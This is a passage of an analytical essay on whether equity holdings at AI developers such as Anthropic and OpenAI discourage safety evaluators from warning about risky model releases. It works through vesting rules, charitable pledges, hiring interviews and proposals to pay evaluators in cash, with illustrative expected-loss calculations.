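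OpenAI's terms gave Kokotajlo a financial reason not to speak, because he could protect his shares by promising to stay silent. Coxon, by contrast, lost his shares by leaving early, and he could have waited two months and then made the same statement. If a four-year grant vests evenly, an eighth of it belongs to the employee after six months, so waiting would have been worth $500,000 on a $4 million grant. Axios doesn't give the size of Coxon's grant.

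Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, where he used to work, so he has a financial interest. But his warning covered the whole industry and could have reduced the value of those shares too.

Equity evidently hadn't stopped either man from wanting to do what he thought was right. We can't tell from their cases how often it keeps people quiet, because employees who say nothing to protect their shares don't make the news. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and had presumably collected their shares before leaving.

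### Vesting and forfeiture rules

New employees used to wait a year for their first shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and ended it that December, and that xAI had made a similar change in the summer. Anthropic's wait was still six months when Coxon left.

According to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025), OpenAI removed the initial wait before new employees' equity starts to vest so that they could take risks without worrying about losing their job before they received any. As the title suggests, it was also competing for staff. The change should still help a new evaluator who wants to object to a release. If she has a $4 million grant that vests monthly over four years and OpenAI dismisses her after three months, she keeps $250,000 instead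 of the nothing she would have kept under the old rule. She still loses the other $3.75 million, so the change removes only a small part of what dismissal would cost her.

A developer can also use vested shares to pressure employees. Staff at a private company usually can't sell their shares whenever they like and may have to wait for the company to organise a sale. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this gives developers enormous leverage, for instance to make employees sign broad confidentiality agreements. They want Congress to add a sentence to the AI whistleblower bills that explicitly defines taking back equity as illegal retaliation.

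Dropping a harsh rule may not be enough if employees still fear it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a US Government Accountability Office finding that broad confidentiality agreements deter reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know that. A developer that has dropped such terms should tell current and former staff in writing that their shares are safe whatever they say about the company.

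### What Anthropic's listing did to the stakes

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) estimates that the company's 5,300 employees held shares worth $232 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, or about $44 million each. At least 400 early employees had $100 million or more.

The average is a poor guide to what a typical evaluator owns. Fore puts the seven founders' stakes at about $19.9 billion each. If the $232 billion includes those stakes, everyone else averages about $17.5 million, and people who joined recently probably have far less.

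Listing also made it easier for employees to sell their shares and weakened the company's control over when they can do so. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. Selling eases the conflict of interest, because money an employee has already taken out doesn't depend on the next launch.

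### The cost of a warning

Consider a safety researcher who owns $40 million of Anthropic shares and is thinking of warning the board about a new model. She believes there is a 20 per cent chance that the warning will cut the share price by 5 per cent. Her expected loss is

$40 million × 0.20 × 0.05 = $400,000

which is more than the $100,000 to $300,000 that a whistleblower would get from a $1 million fine at the SEC's percentages. The same odds give very different losses to people with other stakes.

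| Shares owned | Expected loss from the warning |
|---|---|
| None (paid in cash) | $0 |
| $1 million | $10,000 |
| $10 million | $100,000 |
| $40 million | $400,000 |
| $100 million | $1 million |

The odds are invented, and every loss in the table changes in proportion to the chance that the warning lowers the price. Adding a 10 per cent chance that the warning raises the price by 5 per cent would halve every loss.

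An evaluator paid only in cash loses nothing when the share price falls, but she can still lose her job for raising a warning. If she earns $900,000 a year and the warning creates a 10 per cent chance of losing a year's pay, her expected loss is $90,000. She therefore still needs protection from retaliation.

A larger stake doesn't necessarily make someone more reluctant to speak, either. Every shareholder in the table expects to lose 1 per cent of the value of their shares. A person with $40 million can lose $400,000 without changing how she lives, and she can afford to be out of work. A new colleague with a mortgage and $1 million in unvested shares would lose less from a fall in the price, but she would lose all of them if the company dismissed her. The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 may have made that danger seem more real.

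Employees can lose far more money by forfeiting their shares than from a fall in the share price. On a stake of $2 million, about the size of Kokotajlo's, the warning in the example costs $20,000. An even chance of losing the whole stake is an expected loss of $1 million, 50 times as much. A developer that wants its staff to speak up should therefore first make sure they can't lose vested shares, and only then worry about small movements in the price.

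Ordinary trading also moves the price by much more than 5 per cent. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the market and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. An employee whose wealth has swung by millions of dollars in a week may give little thought to an expected loss of 1 per cent, or she may learn to follow the price closely. Nobody has published evidence on which reaction is more common.

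### Pledging shares to charity

Some employees plan to give away much of their equity, which seems to remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic has encouraged this by matching donations. Until 2024, it reportedly gave three dollars of equity for each dollar employees pledged, for up to half of their equity grant. For employees who joined in 2025 or later, it reportedly matches one for one, for up to a quarter of the grant. Employees who pledged under the earlier terms appear to have kept them.

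The table applies both offers to the researcher with $40 million and assumes that Anthropic's contribution is also in shares.

| Pledge | Expected loss to her | Expected loss to her charities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| A quarter, matched one for one | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Half, matched three for one | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1 million |

Under the earlier terms, the pledge halves her own loss, but her warning now puts $80 million of charitable money at risk. If she cares about the charities as much as about herself, she has two and a half times as much reason to stay silent as she had without the pledge. This motive might be harder to notice than greed, because protecting money for a good cause feels like a duty. The same applies to Anthropic's founders, who have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

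One Anthropic employee who pledged half of his shares to charity has publicly argued that his equity hardly influences him. Other employees who support the same causes hold far more equity than he does, so his shares add almost nothing to his charitable reasons for wanting the company to succeed. He thinks his friends, his colleagues and his secure, prestigious job bias him much more. He also can't recall thinking about his equity when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it money.

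When a reader replied that people don't notice everything that affects their decisions, he accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt him. His first point is more persuasive, but it raises a problem for paying evaluators in cash. If many of his colleagues hope to fund the same causes with Anthropic shares, paying one evaluator in cash would remove her personal stake but leave her charitable stake nearly intact.

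### A question about a share price of zero

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, which is a concern about selection. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that he also worries about retaining employees who are committed to the mission. Equity could lead these employees to leave without weakening their commitment, because someone who has earned enough to fund her own research no longer needs an employer.

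Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* reports that the company tries to screen applicants by giving each one a "culture interview" with an employee. One recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Another wrote on an anonymous website that they had admitted they would not be happy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

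Accounts of the interview question differ on its wording and when it was introduced. Some applicants remember being asked about a collapse in the share price, others about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers receive suggested questions rather than a full script, which could explain the difference. Two former employees said the question is a recent addition, and according to posts by applicants, it was in use by 2025. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said the company has held culture interviews "since day one", but that doesn't establish when this question was added.

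The question is informative only if applicants who care mainly about money answer it differently from those who put the mission first. In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 60 put the mission first. If 54 of those 60 and 12 of the other 40 give the answer the interviewer hopes for, 82 per cent of those who pass put the mission first. Once the question is public and applicants have rehearsed their answers, perhaps 32 of the other 40 also pass. The figure then falls to 63 per cent, barely above the 60 per cent expected from choosing at random.

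Rehearsal is a problem, because some applicants pay thousands of dollars for coaching. The public-sector applicants in Mexico had a similar reason to exaggerate their motives in a questionnaire. Anthropic also asks how applicants handled a moral quandary, which is harder to fake if the interviewer checks the story with someone who was there. Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay, so it learns nothing from what applicants ask for. If it let them exchange shares for a smaller amount of cash, their choice would reveal something about their priorities, although people who doubt the company's prospects would also take the cash.

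Even a perfect question couldn't have kept Anthropic's culture unchanged as it grew. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and it now has more than 5,000 employees. Suppose 90 per cent of the first 200 joined mainly for safety and 40 per cent of the next 4,800 did. The overall share would be 42 per cent, even though nobody had changed their mind. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Growth could explain that struggle without any crowding out. Anthropic told her that it remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

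### Paying evaluators in cash

Since 2024, people who work on AI safety have debated whether to pay employees who judge risk in cash rather than equity. Supporters point out that nearly everyone at an AI developer who is supposed to raise concerns about risk could lose a great deal of money by doing so.

Some critics reply that a shared stake makes a warning more credible. An evaluator who owns shares can tell her colleagues that a delay will hurt her as much as them, so they have less reason to think she is being careless with their money. But her shares would also make her slower to object. Suppose two of ten planned releases are dangerous. An evaluator with shares, who objects only when she is very sure, might stop one dangerous release and no safe ones, while an evaluator paid in cash might stop both dangerous releases but also delay two safe ones.

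The shareholder's warnings are always right, while those of the evaluator paid in cash are right half the time. But if a needless delay costs $50 million and a dangerous release does $1 billion of harm, the shareholder's one missed danger costs $1 billion and the other evaluator's two false alarms cost $100 million. The comparison reverses if managers tire of false alarms and ignore the evaluator paid in cash, because her objections would then prevent nothing. The argument for shares therefore depends on how managers respond to warnings.

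Credibility also depends on the audience. Colleagues know that an evaluator who owns shares could lose money from a delay, but outsiders often suspect that warnings of catastrophe are meant to advertise how powerful a product is. Coxon evidently expected this suspicion, since he insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. An evaluator with no shares would find it easier to convince a regulator.

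A related objection is that if evaluators are paid differently from ordinary employees, colleagues may see them as outsiders and resent their decisions. Supporters of cash answer that a sound process shouldn't depend on how loyal an evaluator seems. They say the company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, then follow that rule whoever makes the assessment. The principle is good, but even people who accept it doubt that AI developers work this way today. No study has examined how colleagues treat evaluators who are paid differently.

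Replacing equity with cash is also expensive. One participant in the debate estimated that a mid-level engineer or researcher at a large AI developer earns $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity for 1,000 people would cost almost $600 million a year. For 50 evaluators, it would cost almost $30 million, a small sum for a company like Anthropic. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

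The larger cost may fall on the evaluators. Someone paid only in cash at Anthropic for the past few years would have missed most of the gains that made her colleagues rich. Able people might avoid the job for that reason, and the recruitment experiments in Zambia and Mexico suggest that a less attractive offer can drive away talented applicants. Those who took the job anyway might be unusually committed. A developer could ease the trade-off by paying part of the money into a broad investment fund, which would grow with the economy and depend much less on the success of the next model.

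New terms would not affect the shares that evaluators already own. A researcher with $40 million in equity would still have it if the company began paying her salary in cash. To remove the conflict, she would have to sell her shares or hand any decision about a release to someone without a large stake. The company would also have to define who counts as an evaluator, and people might hesitate to take such a role if it meant giving up future shares.

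Participants have suggested two other designs. One is equity that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial, but nobody has said who would judge that or when. The other is to pay evaluators nothing until they are proved right, then give them an enormous prize. Few people could afford to work on those terms, and those who could might be getting money from someone else with their own interests. The participant who raised the credibility argument as the strongest objection still thought developers should pay evaluators in cash.

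Anthropic applies a version of the same idea to choosing its board. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust run by "financially disinterested" trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board, using special shares that have no economic value. This addresses the conflict of interest among the people who choose directors. But the trustees don't test models, and the board depends on information from employees who may own a lot of stock.

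### Staff who speak out anyway

Equity does not reliably stop people at AI developers from speaking out. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers, including senior executives at competing companies, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to pace frontier AI development, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026). *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7, 2026) describes their letter more strongly, as a call to slow development so that safety and security measures can catch up.

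After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger was still working there and presumably owned shares.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic went public, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

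This is fairly good evidence against crowding out in the strict sense. Employees' wealth had just reached a record, and many still seemed to care a great deal about safety, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wealth has made staff indifferent. But the evidence can't rule out some loss of motivation, because they might have cared even more without the money, and more capable models would have alarmed them in any case.

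This is much weaker evidence against a conflict of interest. Signing a letter with more than 1,200 other people, some of them executives, carries little risk of dismissal. The letter also asked for government help in pacing the whole industry, which wouldn't put any one company behind its competitors. An evaluator who tries to stop her own employer's next launch has no such group behind her and may cost her colleagues money. The Axios report covers what employees believe and discuss, but someone can believe a model is dangerous and still decide not to block its release. Hubinger's statement is stronger evidence because he criticised his own employer under his own name, but he is one person in a senior position.

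On the next date when Anthropic's employees can sell shares, everyone other than the founders will become free to sell another 35 per cent, whatever they think about safety. If the researcher with $40 million sells all she is allowed to, including the first 10 per cent, her stake will fall to $22 million and the expected cost of her warning will fall from $400,000 to $220,000. Anthropic could compare how often employees with large and small holdings object to releases before and after that date. If objections rose most among people who had just become able to sell a lot, that would suggest a conflict of interest rather than crowding out, provided the company followed the same people and accounted for changes in the models they were judging.
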